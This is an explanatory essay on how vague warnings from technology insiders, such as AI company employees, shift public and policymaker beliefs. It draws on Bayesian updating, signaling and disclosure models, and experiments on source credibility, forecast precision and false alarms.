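# How nonspecific warnings from industry insiders shift public and policymaker beliefs

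## What a listener can learn from a warning that gives no details

People who work on a technology sometimes warn the public that it is dangerous without giving details an outsider could check. Molecular biologists did this with gene splicing in the 1970s, US senators with secret surveillance before 2013, and employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies with AI in the 2020s. A secrecy law or employment contract may forbid speakers from giving details, or publishing the details may do harm, as it would with instructions for breaking into a computer. Speakers may also have no details to give, only a judgement formed over years of work. Listeners often have to decide what to believe without knowing which reason applies.

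An *insider* is a person whose work gives them access to information about a technology that the public lacks. A *nonspecific warning* is a public claim of danger that names no event, document, date or measurement an outsider could check. A *checkable claim* is one that someone other than the speaker can confirm or refute with evidence they can obtain. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) draws much the same distinction for sellers. A jeweller who states a diamond's weight makes a checkable claim, since anyone with a scale can test it. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not checkable, mainly because "best" is too vague to test. The doctor may know that the claim is true, but explaining why could take something like four years of medical school, and the patient has to choose a doctor before then.

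### The parts of a warning

Few warnings are vague in every respect. A warning can state or omit the harm, the mechanism that would produce it, the evidence, the date, the party responsible and the action the speaker wants. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, was fairly exact about some of these and silent on others. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives a harm and a rough date. According to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he also identified responsible parties and outlined a mechanism by accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving systems, and he called for coordination across the industry.

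Evidence for Jacob Coxon's warning is hard to find, and because he said "could", a quiet decade would not prove him wrong. His claim about his colleagues is the easiest part to check, since an anonymous survey could establish what people at AI companies believe, though not whether they are right. A week after the warning, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) paired an interview with him with OpenAI's announcement of six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, which an investigator can ask to see.

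Researchers who study emergency alerts also break warnings into parts, usually five: who is speaking, what the hazard is, where it will strike, when, and what people should do. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, adds how bad the impact will be and how likely it is. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues had participants read a warning about a wildfire or a chemical release that was either complete or missing one of the five items. The effect of an omission depended on both the item and the hazard, so no single item makes a warning work. The list applies imperfectly to warnings about technology. It doesn't include evidence, presumably because the standing of a fire service or weather office makes its warnings credible, but an engineer who has just resigned has no such standing.

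Terrorism alerts are a closer parallel to insider warnings, because the officials who issue them hold intelligence that they will not publish. The United States ran a colour-coded alert system after the attacks of 2001. *Terror alert system is too vague, congressional researchers say* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that officials cited intelligence each time they raised the level, but gave no specifics and named no facility, region, state or company at special risk. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, warned that the public might begin to disregard the alerts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that alerts give the nature, place and time of the threat as far as possible. In August 2004 the government raised the level for the financial sector alone, in a few named places. It was able to give exact locations while keeping its sources secret,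 and an insider under a confidentiality agreement can sometimes do the same.

### Five things a warning can change

"Did the warning work?" is too blunt a question, because a warning can act on at least five things:

- belief in the danger;
- trust in the speaker;
- trust in the company or industry;
- salience, meaning how high the issue ranks among the things people or politicians attend to;
- support for action, such as a law, an audit or a pause.

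A warning can change one of these without changing the others. Someone who already thought a technology dangerous may learn nothing from a resignation letter but start to care about the issue more than about taxes. A legislator may doubt the danger but vote for an inspection regime as an inexpensive way to find out. A voter may fully believe the warning but oppose the bill because they expect it to fail. Listeners may trust a company more after an employee's warning if they conclude that its staff are free to speak. Sutton and colleagues accordingly measured belief, the decision to act and trust in the issuing organisation separately. A poll showing that worry has risen is weak evidence of change in the other four, and a new law is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind.

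### How far belief should move

Belief in the danger is the one outcome for which there is a standard of correctness. Take a listener who puts the chance of some grave danger at 10%, which in odds is 1 to 9. An insider then warns of it and gives no details. Assume that 60% of such insiders would warn if the danger were real, and that 20% would warn if it were not, since people can be mistaken or bear a grudge. The warning is then three times as probable in the first case as in the second. This figure of 3 is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief, the listener multiplies the old odds by it:

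new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. The listener should take the danger much more seriously than before but still think the insider is probably wrong.

A second warning of the same kind multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 1 to 1, or 50%, but only if it is fully independent, meaning that the second insider reasoned from different evidence and would have spoken whatever the first one did. A colleague who repeats the same conclusion from the same test results adds very little. If the colleague would join in 70% of the time when the danger is real and 65% of the time when it is not, the second warning multiplies the odds by about 1.08, which raises belief from 25% to 26%.

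Suppose that instead of warnings, the listener has a document, such as an internal test report, that is 30 times likelier to exist if the danger is real than if it is not. The original odds of 1 to 9 become 30 to 9, raising the probability from 10% to about 77%. Three fully independent warnings would raise it to 75%, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27, so vague testimony can add up to strong evidence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, observed that the form of a signal is in theory irrelevant to what it can convey; it may be a table of experimental data or a television news show. What matters is how much likelier the signal is if the danger is real than if it is not. In practice, warnings from insiders at one company are not fully independent, because these people read the same memos and talk to each other.

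Nobody knows the true values of the 60% and the 20%, and most arguments about whether to heed an insider depend on the second number, which is how often people like this warn when nothing is wrong. If it is 50% and the first number stays at 60%, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the warning raises belief only from 10% to about 12%.

In practice, the listener hears from whichever insider chooses to speak, whereas the calculation above assumes one picked in advance. Among ten independent insiders with the same habits, the chance that at least one warns is almost 100% if the danger is real, and 89% if it is not. Learning only that someone in the group has warned therefore has a ratio of about 1.1, and belief should reach 11%. If the listener also knew that the other nine had considered the matter freely and kept quiet, each silence would halve the odds of danger, because an insider stays quiet 40%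 of the time if the danger is real and 80% if it is not. Belief would then fall below a tenth of one percent. That figure is too low for most real warnings, because few employees are free in this sense. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) cites several studies in which people who perceive a threat of retaliation are less inclined to report wrongdoing, so silence from nine frightened colleagues is much weaker evidence of safety than silence from nine unworried ones.

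The number of speakers can also mislead in the other direction. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models several potential victims deciding whether to accuse the same person. When the punishment for a conviction is large relative to the benefit of the crime, each has more reason to report if the others do. Their reports then depend on their guesses about what others will report as well as on what happened, and in the extreme case carry almost no information. An open letter raises the same concern, since people may sign because their friends have.

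Other models leave more room for corroboration. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, assumes that genuine reports are more likely than vexatious ones to attract a high rate of support. It also assumes that support makes no difference for trivial complaints, which managers dismiss regardless, or for the gravest violations, which outsiders can verify. The assumption about grave violations does not fit warnings about new technology, because the harm they allege may be just as grave but lies in the future, so outsiders cannot yet verify it. Listeners therefore have to rely on testimony in the grave cases where the model assumes that outsiders can check the facts.

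A warning that gives no details can still carry some information. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, showed that an authority can infer limits on how much corruption there is using only reports it cannot verify, even when the people reporting have different motives for telling the truth or lying. Their result concerns the overall level of corruption under a policy the authority can adjust, not whether one particular accuser is right, which is usually what someone listening to a lone insider wants to know.

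### Talk that costs nothing

How often an insider would warn without cause depends partly on what they might lose or gain by warning. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that cannot be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much such a message can convey when sender and receiver want different things. In their model, the sender privately observes a number and sends a message about it, which may include added noise. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which interval the number lies in.

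Suppose the danger of a technology lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with all levels equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. An insider, who knows the level, wants rules 10 points stricter. Each wants the rules to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, an insider who knew the level was 40 would report 50. A regulator who foresaw this would subtract 10, the insider would respond by adding 20, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

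The insider can still credibly send two coarse messages, "below 30" and "above 30". The regulator assumes the level is in the middle of the stated range, so it sets the rules at 15 after the first message and at 65 after the second. An insider who knows the level is 20 wants the rules at 30. The honest message leads to rules 15 points too low and the exaggerated one to rules 35 points too high, so the insider is honest. A small exaggeration would help the insider, but these two messages allow only a large one. The boundary is 30 because an insider who knows the level is exactly 30 wants the rules at 40, which is 25 points from either outcome.

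The number of grades depends on the conflict of interest. A gap of 2 points between the two parties' aims would leave room for five credible messages. A gap of 25 or more leaves none, so the regulator does best to ignore the insider. According to lecture slides on the model from Columbia University, how much information can pass is linked to how well preferences align. The slides also describe a simpler game in which players talk before they act, and where it is always possible that the talk means nothing. If everyone expects warnings to be noise, nobody has a reason to word them carefully.

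A vague warning is therefore only weak evidence that the speaker's knowledge is vague. The insider in the example knew the exact level but could credibly convey only "high". It also follows that listeners will learn less from a speaker they suspect of wanting strict rules for other reasons. They have less reason to be suspicious of a *statement against interest*, a claim that appears to harm the person or company making it, but they need to know what the speaker's interests are. An AI executive who calls the company's own product dangerous may be putting off customers or impressing investors with its power, and listeners can't tell which from the words alone.

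### Acts that cost something

Insiders who cannot show evidence can make a sacrifice instead. The theory goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which treats education as a way for able workers to signal their ability to employers, who cannot observe it directly. If a degree takes able people less effort than it takes others, it can separate the two groups, even if the course taught them nothing useful. *Signaling and Screening* (LSE, 2009), lecture notes on Spence's paper, states the condition that the cost of the signal must be negatively correlated with productivity. A sacrifice is therefore informative only if it is greater for those who lack the quality in question.

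A warning that gives no details can still be evidence of the speaker's sincerity if it comes with a *costly signal*, an act, such as giving up pay or shares, that would be unattractive to someone who did not believe the message. An employee who thinks the company is heading for catastrophe gives up less, in their own view, by resigning than a colleague who expects a long and lucrative career there. A resignation is less informative if the employee already had a better offer elsewhere, because they give up little whatever they believe.

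Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of the 20% of insiders who would warn when there is no danger are honestly mistaken and half don't believe what they say. Suppose also that having to resign and forfeit shares would deter everyone in the second half and nobody else. Then 60% of insiders would warn if there were a danger and 10% if there were not. The likelihood ratio is 6, and a warning raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 40%, instead of to 25%. A bigger sacrifice would not raise it further, because the honestly mistaken would make that sacrifice too. A sacrifice is good evidence about the speaker but only indirect evidence about the technology, so trust in the speaker can reasonably rise much further than belief in the danger.

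### What the missing evidence implies

Sceptics often answer a nonspecific warning by saying that if the speaker had any evidence, they would show it. A serious argument supports this retort, but it applies to evidence that a speaker can withhold but cannot fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this situation with cheap talk, the other main way economists have modelled communication.

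Grossman explained the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as they like, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. The seller states the full number because they know that buyers reason like this.

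The same reasoning applies to an insider who wants to be believed. Suppose every insider has one of five equally common files of evidence. Listeners who saw the file would put the danger at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%, depending on which one it was.

1. Listeners at first treat an insider who shows nothing as average, and put the danger at 50%. Insiders with the 90% and 70% files do better by showing them.
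2. Only the three weaker files now remain hidden. Their average is 30%, so the insider with the 50% file shows it.
3. The average of the last two is 20%, and the insider with the 30% file follows.
4. Anyone who still shows nothing must hold the 10% file.

Milgrom proved a general version for a salesman and a buyer. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant. If the same held for warnings, the sceptic would be right that an insider who asserts a danger without showing evidence has none worth showing.

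The proof needs two conditions that insiders seldom meet. One is that the insider loses nothing by disclosing. Jovanovic (1982), *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, is a standard reference for cases where disclosure does carry a loss. In the example, if showing a file hurts the insider as much as losing 25 points of belief, the holder of the 90% file still shows it, because doing so raises belief by 40 points. The average of the hidden files then drops to 40%, so the holder of the 70% file would gain 30 points and shows it too. That lowers the average to 30%, and the holder of the 50% file, who would gain only 20 points, keeps quiet. Silence now covers everything from 10% to 50%. If the loss were equal to 60 points, even the holder of the 90% file would keep quiet.

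An employee who discloses details may be sued or lose shares. Disclosure may also endanger other people if the evidence shows how to cause the harm. Jovanovic concluded that sellers in his model disclose more than is good for society, though he cautioned that his results seemed to depend on the assumption that nobody can lie. Confidential channels reduce the risks of disclosure but don't remove them. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reports a concern to an independent auditor. If the auditor investigates the firm soon afterwards, the timing alone may expose the employee. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the published version of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's paper, concludes from this kind of leak that an authority will stop receiving reports if it responds to them too readily.

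The other condition is that listeners know the speaker holds evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real listeners cannot do. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. One answer economists take from his paper is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any. The five-file example changes in the same way if half of all insiders have no file, only a general judgement that leaves listeners at 50%. With disclosure free again, insiders with the three strongest files still show them. Those with the 30% and 10% files withhold them, and listeners cannot distinguish these insiders from the ones with no file. Listeners who work this out put the danger at about 41%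 when they see no evidence, instead of the 10% they would have reached under the original argument.

The sceptic's retort is therefore strongest against an insider who claims to have evidence and could have released it safely, and weak against one who faces a heavy penalty or reports only a general judgement. Listeners can draw the same inference about a company that could easily publish reassuring test results but doesn't, though this too is weaker when publishing would be difficult or risky. In practice, listeners may not draw it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found in a laboratory game that many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who said nothing.

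Grossman's remedy for sellers whose quality is too hard to verify is a warranty. Buyers cannot inspect how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. The closest equivalent for an insider is to stake money or reputation on a dated prediction of something observable, such as a model passing a certain test by a certain month. The insider can do this without revealing any documents, and others can check the prediction when the date arrives. This works for early signs of danger but not for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

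## Experiments on credibility, precision and repeated alarms

Bayes' theorem specifies how much a warning should change a careful listener's beliefs. Psychologists have measured how much people's beliefs actually change, usually by varying who delivers a message, how precise it is, or how often the source has been wrong before, while keeping the rest the same. Most of this work concerns weather, share prices, courtrooms or student opinion, so it applies to insiders' warnings about technology only by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others.

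### Who is speaking

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed subjects, with a supposed author named at the end of each. For each article, some students saw a name that most of the class trusted and others saw one that most distrusted. One article, on whether an atomic-powered submarine could yet be built, was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

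The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom read four articles. The share of opinions that moved towards the author's position exceeded the share that moved away by 23 percentage points after articles with a trusted name, and by 6.6 points after articles with a distrusted one. The gap was widest for the submarine article, which had a net shift of 36 points when attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when attributed to *Pravda*. The article on the future of cinemas shifted opinion slightly more when attributed to a gossip columnist than to *Fortune* magazine. The name affected whether students accepted the conclusion, but they learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly for one and 82% for the other.

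Oppenheimer writing about atomic engines is fairly close to an insider speaking about a technology. The articles, however, were full of facts, and a nonspecific warning has few. The name may well matter more when a reader has little else to go on, but this design couldn't test that. It also had no version without a name, so the gap might come entirely from students rejecting *Pravda*, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledged. This limitation matters here because an engineer who speaks out is usually unknown to the public, and the experiment didn't compare a trusted name with an unknown one.

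Four weeks later the students answered the same questions, and the gap had disappeared. Net movement had fallen to about 12 points for trusted sources and risen to 14 for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers at first reject what a suspect source says, but later remember the content without connecting it with the source.

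Later researchers had great trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues ran 16 experiments, published in 1988, and repeated an earlier successful one. They obtained the effect reliably when people noted the important arguments in a message, learned only afterwards of a reason to discount it, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. News of an insider's warning rarely meets these conditions, because the report usually names the speaker at the start and a nonspecific warning offers few arguments to note. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where a speaker and a position are so closely linked that anyone who thinks of the issue also thinks of the person. An employer who discredits a well-known critic may therefore do lasting damage to the persuasiveness of the critic's warning.

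Famous names also bring other associations, such as familiarity or party loyalty. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this by inventing a news outlet called 24hr Nation and varying its reputation. Their experiment began in October 2020 with 2,497 Americans, of whom 1,635 stayed for all three rounds. Some read that the outlet had won an award for independence and met every standard of a media watchdog. Others read that it had won a mock award for bad journalism and severely violated basic standards. A control group saw only its name and logo. Everyone then read articles attributed to its editorial board, some arguing a political position and some on harmless subjects such as hiking.

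The invented reputation clearly affected trust in the outlet. Bad reports lowered trust by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale compared with the control group, and roughly half of the reputation's effect on trust remained about six days after participants last read about the outlet's quality. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess found no evidence that reputation affected how persuasive the outlet's article was on subsidies for workers whose hours had been cut, which is not a very partisan issue. They found some evidence of an effect on gun control and trade, mostly when a well-regarded outlet argued the conservative side. Trust in a speaker can therefore change considerably while belief in what the speaker says hardly changes.

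People who read that 24hr Nation was excellent also became slightly more negative about the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*, though the researchers treated this result as only suggestive. If something similar happens with technology companies, an employee who becomes known for candour could make silent colleagues look worse without accusing them.

Insiders are often both expert and biased. They know the technology well, but may also hold a grudge, work for a rival or support a cause. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, studied this combination in five experiments on the value of used cars. Judges received estimates from people who had inspected a car. These sources varied in their knowledge of mechanics, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. The more a source knew about mechanics, the more that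 source's estimate influenced the judges' own. But a judge who knows that a mechanic is the seller's friend can guess which way the estimate is biased, while someone who hears an engineer denounce a former employer may not know which way the engineer is biased.

### Speaking against one's own side

Listeners give extra weight to a claim that seems to go against the speaker's interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966) by having a criminal argue about the powers of the courts. Despite his low standing, he was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, but he had little influence when he argued for reducing their powers, which would have benefited him.

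Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published a fuller test in 1978, and *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis by Wood (1978), described its design. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech calling for major changes in how the company disposed of its waste, at some risk to its finances. Across versions, the lawyer had previously worked with either industry or environmentalists. The audience was either company workers, who would dislike the message, or environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

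The speech was more persuasive when it ran against the lawyer's background or the audience's wishes, but for different reasons. Participants thought that a lawyer who told an audience what it wanted to hear was insincere. They thought that a lawyer with an environmental past who gave an environmental speech was sincere, but suspected that his past had distorted his view of the facts. Eagly and her colleagues called an unwillingness to say what one really thinks *reporting bias*, and a distorted view of the facts *knowledge bias*. An insider's resignation can ease suspicion of reporting bias but does much less to ease suspicion of knowledge bias, since an engineer who has spent years among colleagues who all expect disaster may have an unrepresentative picture of the facts.

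In her own experiment, Wood tested people who already disagreed with the speaker. She had 288 women studying psychology read an interview in which a student, Jim H., argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, whichever side the reader opposed. Some had first read an interview about free speech that led them to expect him to take the other side. They judged him less biased, and thought his view was based more on factual evidence, than did readers who found his position predictable. The effect on readers' own opinions was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. According to the results section, opinions moved more when Jim H. took the predictable side, but according to the discussion, they moved more when he took the unexpected one. The experiment therefore supports the idea that taking an unexpected position makes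 a speaker seem fairer, but isn't good evidence that it makes the speaker more persuasive.

Readers who were surprised by Jim H.'s position remembered fewer of his arguments than readers who knew nothing about his background. Wood thought they paid less attention to what he said because they already had a good reason to believe him. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken had found better recall after a surprising message, which Wood attributed to its topics, sexually transmitted disease and the job market, mattering more to students. If she was right, a surprising speaker can persuade people with fewer details when the subject seems remote to them, but they will pay closer attention once it affects their own jobs or health.

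All of these effects depend on listeners having no other explanation for the statement. According to the underlying theory, people look for the cause of a statement, and they are less likely to think the facts prompted it if the speaker's background, the audience or a reward could explain it. The criminal who wanted stronger courts had no obvious ulterior motive, whereas an executive who calls the company's own product dangerous may hope to make it sound powerful.

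### Exact figures and confident voices

Insiders who warn that something is "likely" to happen "soon" could often give a probability and a date, such as "70%" and "by March 2028". *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) tested how listeners judge such precision in two experiments, both described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In one, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, such as 21 miles or 20.85 miles, and estimated how confident those people had been. They rated people who gave more digits as more confident. In the other, volunteers played a game modelled on *The Price Is Right*, in which audience members suggested prices. Players preferred advice from people who had suggested figures like $63 to advice from people who had suggested figures like $60.

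Relying on confidence is sensible as long as people generally sound surer when they know more and have no reason to mislead. Advisers in the price game had no reason to mislead, because they had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Insiders who want stricter rules may have one, and a regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model would ignore their exact figures. The experiments on precision therefore probably overstate how much a more precise figure would help a campaigner whose aims are well known.

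Some listeners also take confidence as a bad sign. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* compared people who scored high and low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took a highly confident forecaster to be an expert, while high scorers tended to see incompetence unless the context suggested that the matter was fairly certain. When advisers made several predictions, people also took variation in confidence as a sign of expertise, so an adviser could look more expert while being less confident on average. An insider who is nearly certain about what happened in a meeting but openly unsure about what will happen in ten years may seem more credible to such an audience than one who is equally sure of both.

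A confident speaker can lose more credibility than an unsure one when both turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments on how people judge testimony, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one about a car accident, described in The Psychologist, participants at first believed a confident witness more than an unsure one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible.

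The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it damaged the confident witness's credibility more because it showed that this person could be sure and wrong, which gave listeners a reason to doubt everything else the witness was sure about. In two follow-up experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between opposing witnesses and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Participants cared whether a witness had good reason to believe what they said. The match between how sure someone is and how often they are right is called *calibration*. An insider who gives an exact date for an internal meeting and gets it wrong may lead people to doubt a warning that did not depend on the date. Oppenheimer made much the same point about his own findings in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, saying that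 a precise adviser also has to be accurate.

Warnings are about the future, whereas witnesses usually describe past events. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied forecasts in two experiments with 258 and 601 participants. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said that a large rise in the price was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a probability of about 20% or 70% in the first experiment and 25% or 75% in the second. In the story, participants followed the advice and learned what had happened to the price. They then rated the adviser's accuracy, responsibility for the result and future trustworthiness, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 0 to 10.

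The outcome mattered far more than the wording. Advisers whose forecasts pointed the right way averaged 7.0 in the first experiment and 5.5 in the second. Those whose forecasts pointed the wrong way averaged 3.9 and 2.6. Whether the adviser had used words or numbers made no overall difference. It did matter for forecasts of unlikely events:

| What the adviser forecast | What happened | Who was more credible |
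|---|---|---|
| A rise is unlikely, or about a 20–25% chance | The price rose | The adviser who gave a number |
| A rise is unlikely, or about a 20–25% chance | The price fell | The adviser who said "unlikely" |
| A rise is likely, or about a 70–75% chance | The price rose or fell | No clear difference |

Jenkins, Harris and Lark had already found the pattern in the top row, in experiments that Collins and Mandel set out to replicate. Forecasters kept more credibility after a supposedly improbable event if they had given a number or a range such as 10–30%. Those earlier experiments tested only forecasts that turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel added forecasts that turned out right, and for these the advantage reversed. The differences were large in their first experiment, with a *d* of 0.96 when the price rose and 0.80 when it fell. In the second, they were 0.80 and 0.46. (*d* is the gap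 between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, a measure of spread; researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

Collins and Mandel attributed the reversal to the advice listeners infer from a forecast. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like a recommendation not to buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the event happening, even though it probably won't. In the second experiment, credibility depended heavily on whether the outcome matched this implied advice. When the researchers controlled for that match, the distance between forecast and outcome had practically no connection with credibility.

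This is awkward for an insider who wants to be exact about a grave but improbable danger. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a disaster by 2030 at 20%, and no disaster happens. The forecast made that outcome four times as likely as a disaster, but listeners who heard "20%" as "prepare for this" may still count it as a false alarm. The experiment concerned a share price and a single adviser, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an insider who gives a modest probability also needs to state clearly what they expect to happen and, separately, what people should do about it. Collins and Mandel similarly recommended using numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice.

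A verbal warning can leave a listener with almost any probability in mind. In the second experiment, people who read "unlikely" gave an average probability of 48%, with very widely spread answers, while those who read "likely" gave an average of 63%. Two people who both say they agree with a verbal warning may therefore believe quite different things. Jacob Coxon's warning used the word "could", which doesn't specify any probability.

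Insiders might also worry that admitting uncertainty would make them look weak. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on how such admissions affect trust, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that it was uncertain. Both additions made people see the figure as less certain. The range reduced trust only slightly, while the verbal statement reduced trust in the figure more and also lowered trust in its source. In the BBC experiment the effects were smaller and trust did not change significantly.

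The figures came from official statistics about the present, and nobody had a stake in exaggerating them, so people may trust a former employee's forecast of disaster less. Even so, a range seems a reasonable compromise for an insider who can honestly give one. Others can check it later, and a small error does less harm than it would with a single exact figure. A speaker who gives no figures is harder to refute but loses the advantage that precise speakers have before anyone knows who was right.

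### Alarms that do not come true

A warning also changes how people respond to the next one. The *cry-wolf effect* is when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones did not come true. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, which are frequent and which people soon learn were right or wrong.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested in the laboratory whether false alarms make people less likely to follow later advice. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation each night, then decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if untreated roads froze. The researchers varied how often the recommendation to use salt was unnecessary. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate had no significant effect on whether people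 followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions. People seem to tolerate a false alarm better if they knew in advance how likely it was.

Outside the laboratory, higher false-alarm rates have been associated with more deaths and injuries from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004, controlling for factors such as storm strength. They defined an area's false-alarm rate as the share of its recent tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where this rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. False alarms were not randomly assigned, so some other feature of these areas may account for part of the difference, but the result held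 when Simmons and Sutter measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

A tornado warning names a place and a time, proves right or wrong within the hour, and comes from the same weather office as the next one. Insider warnings tend to come from different people, and a nonspecific one may never reach a date at which it fails. This protects the speaker from formal refutation, but people can still grow tired of hearing about a catastrophe that hasn't arrived. The weather studies don't show how far one insider's failed forecast reduces attention to another insider's warning. If listeners think of "people from AI companies" as a single source, as they do a weather office, a careless forecast could damage the credibility of colleagues who had been careful.

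With the American colour-coded terror alerts, the public usually could not tell even afterwards whether an alarm had been justified. A quiet month might mean that there had been no plot, or that the alert had deterred one. From the system's start in March 2002 to its end in April 2011, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours from green to red. The level for air travel rose in August 2006 and stayed at orange, the second highest, for the remaining years, so it gave the public no new information during that time. An official review in 2009 found considerable indifference to the system and a lack of public confidence in it.

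*The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), by the sociologist Robb Willer, compared the dates of government terror warnings, including changes in the colour-coded alert level, with Gallup polls on President George W. Bush. A warning was associated with a rise of almost three percentage points in his approval rating. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although the warnings had nothing to do with the economy. Because the study relied on timing, other events in the same weeks may explain some of the increase in approval. The findings on how long the rise lasted were mixed.

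Listeners who know that a government gains from a rise in approval have a reason to discount its next alert. They have the same reason to be suspicious of a company that warns about a technology and then presents itself as the responsible developer. They have less reason to suspect a former employee, unless the warning brings that person attention or a new job.

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new alerts were to describe the threat as fully as secrecy allowed, advise people what to do, and expire on a stated date unless officials renewed them, so no alert would stay in force by default. But the standard for issuing an alert was so demanding that the department issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it added bulletins, which had a less demanding standard and covered general threats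 with no specific plot behind them, because officials had found that they sometimes wanted to warn people before they could be specific. Many insiders are in the same position. Even when they have no details to give, they could set a date for reviewing the warning and say what would make them withdraw it.

### Fear, and the people who have to act

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 papers on frightening messages, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 participants. The messages had a positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour taken together, with a *d* of 0.29. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message will have moved further in the intended direction than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, against 50% if the message had no effect. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear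 appeals reliably backfired. These results count against another common objection to alarming messages, that they paralyse people or make them look away.

The messages were more effective when they told people what they could do about the danger (*d* = 0.43) than when they did not (*d* = 0.21), though alarm alone still had some influence. Most of the studies dealt with health, where the listener can stop smoking or take a test. A member of the public who hears that a technology may cause a catastrophe can vote, sign a petition or write to a representative, but none of these removes the danger to that person. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to a warning that asks for nothing, and even it may be too high. The effect was also larger for actions that people need to take only once, so a warning may be somewhat better at getting a signature than at holding political attention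 for years.

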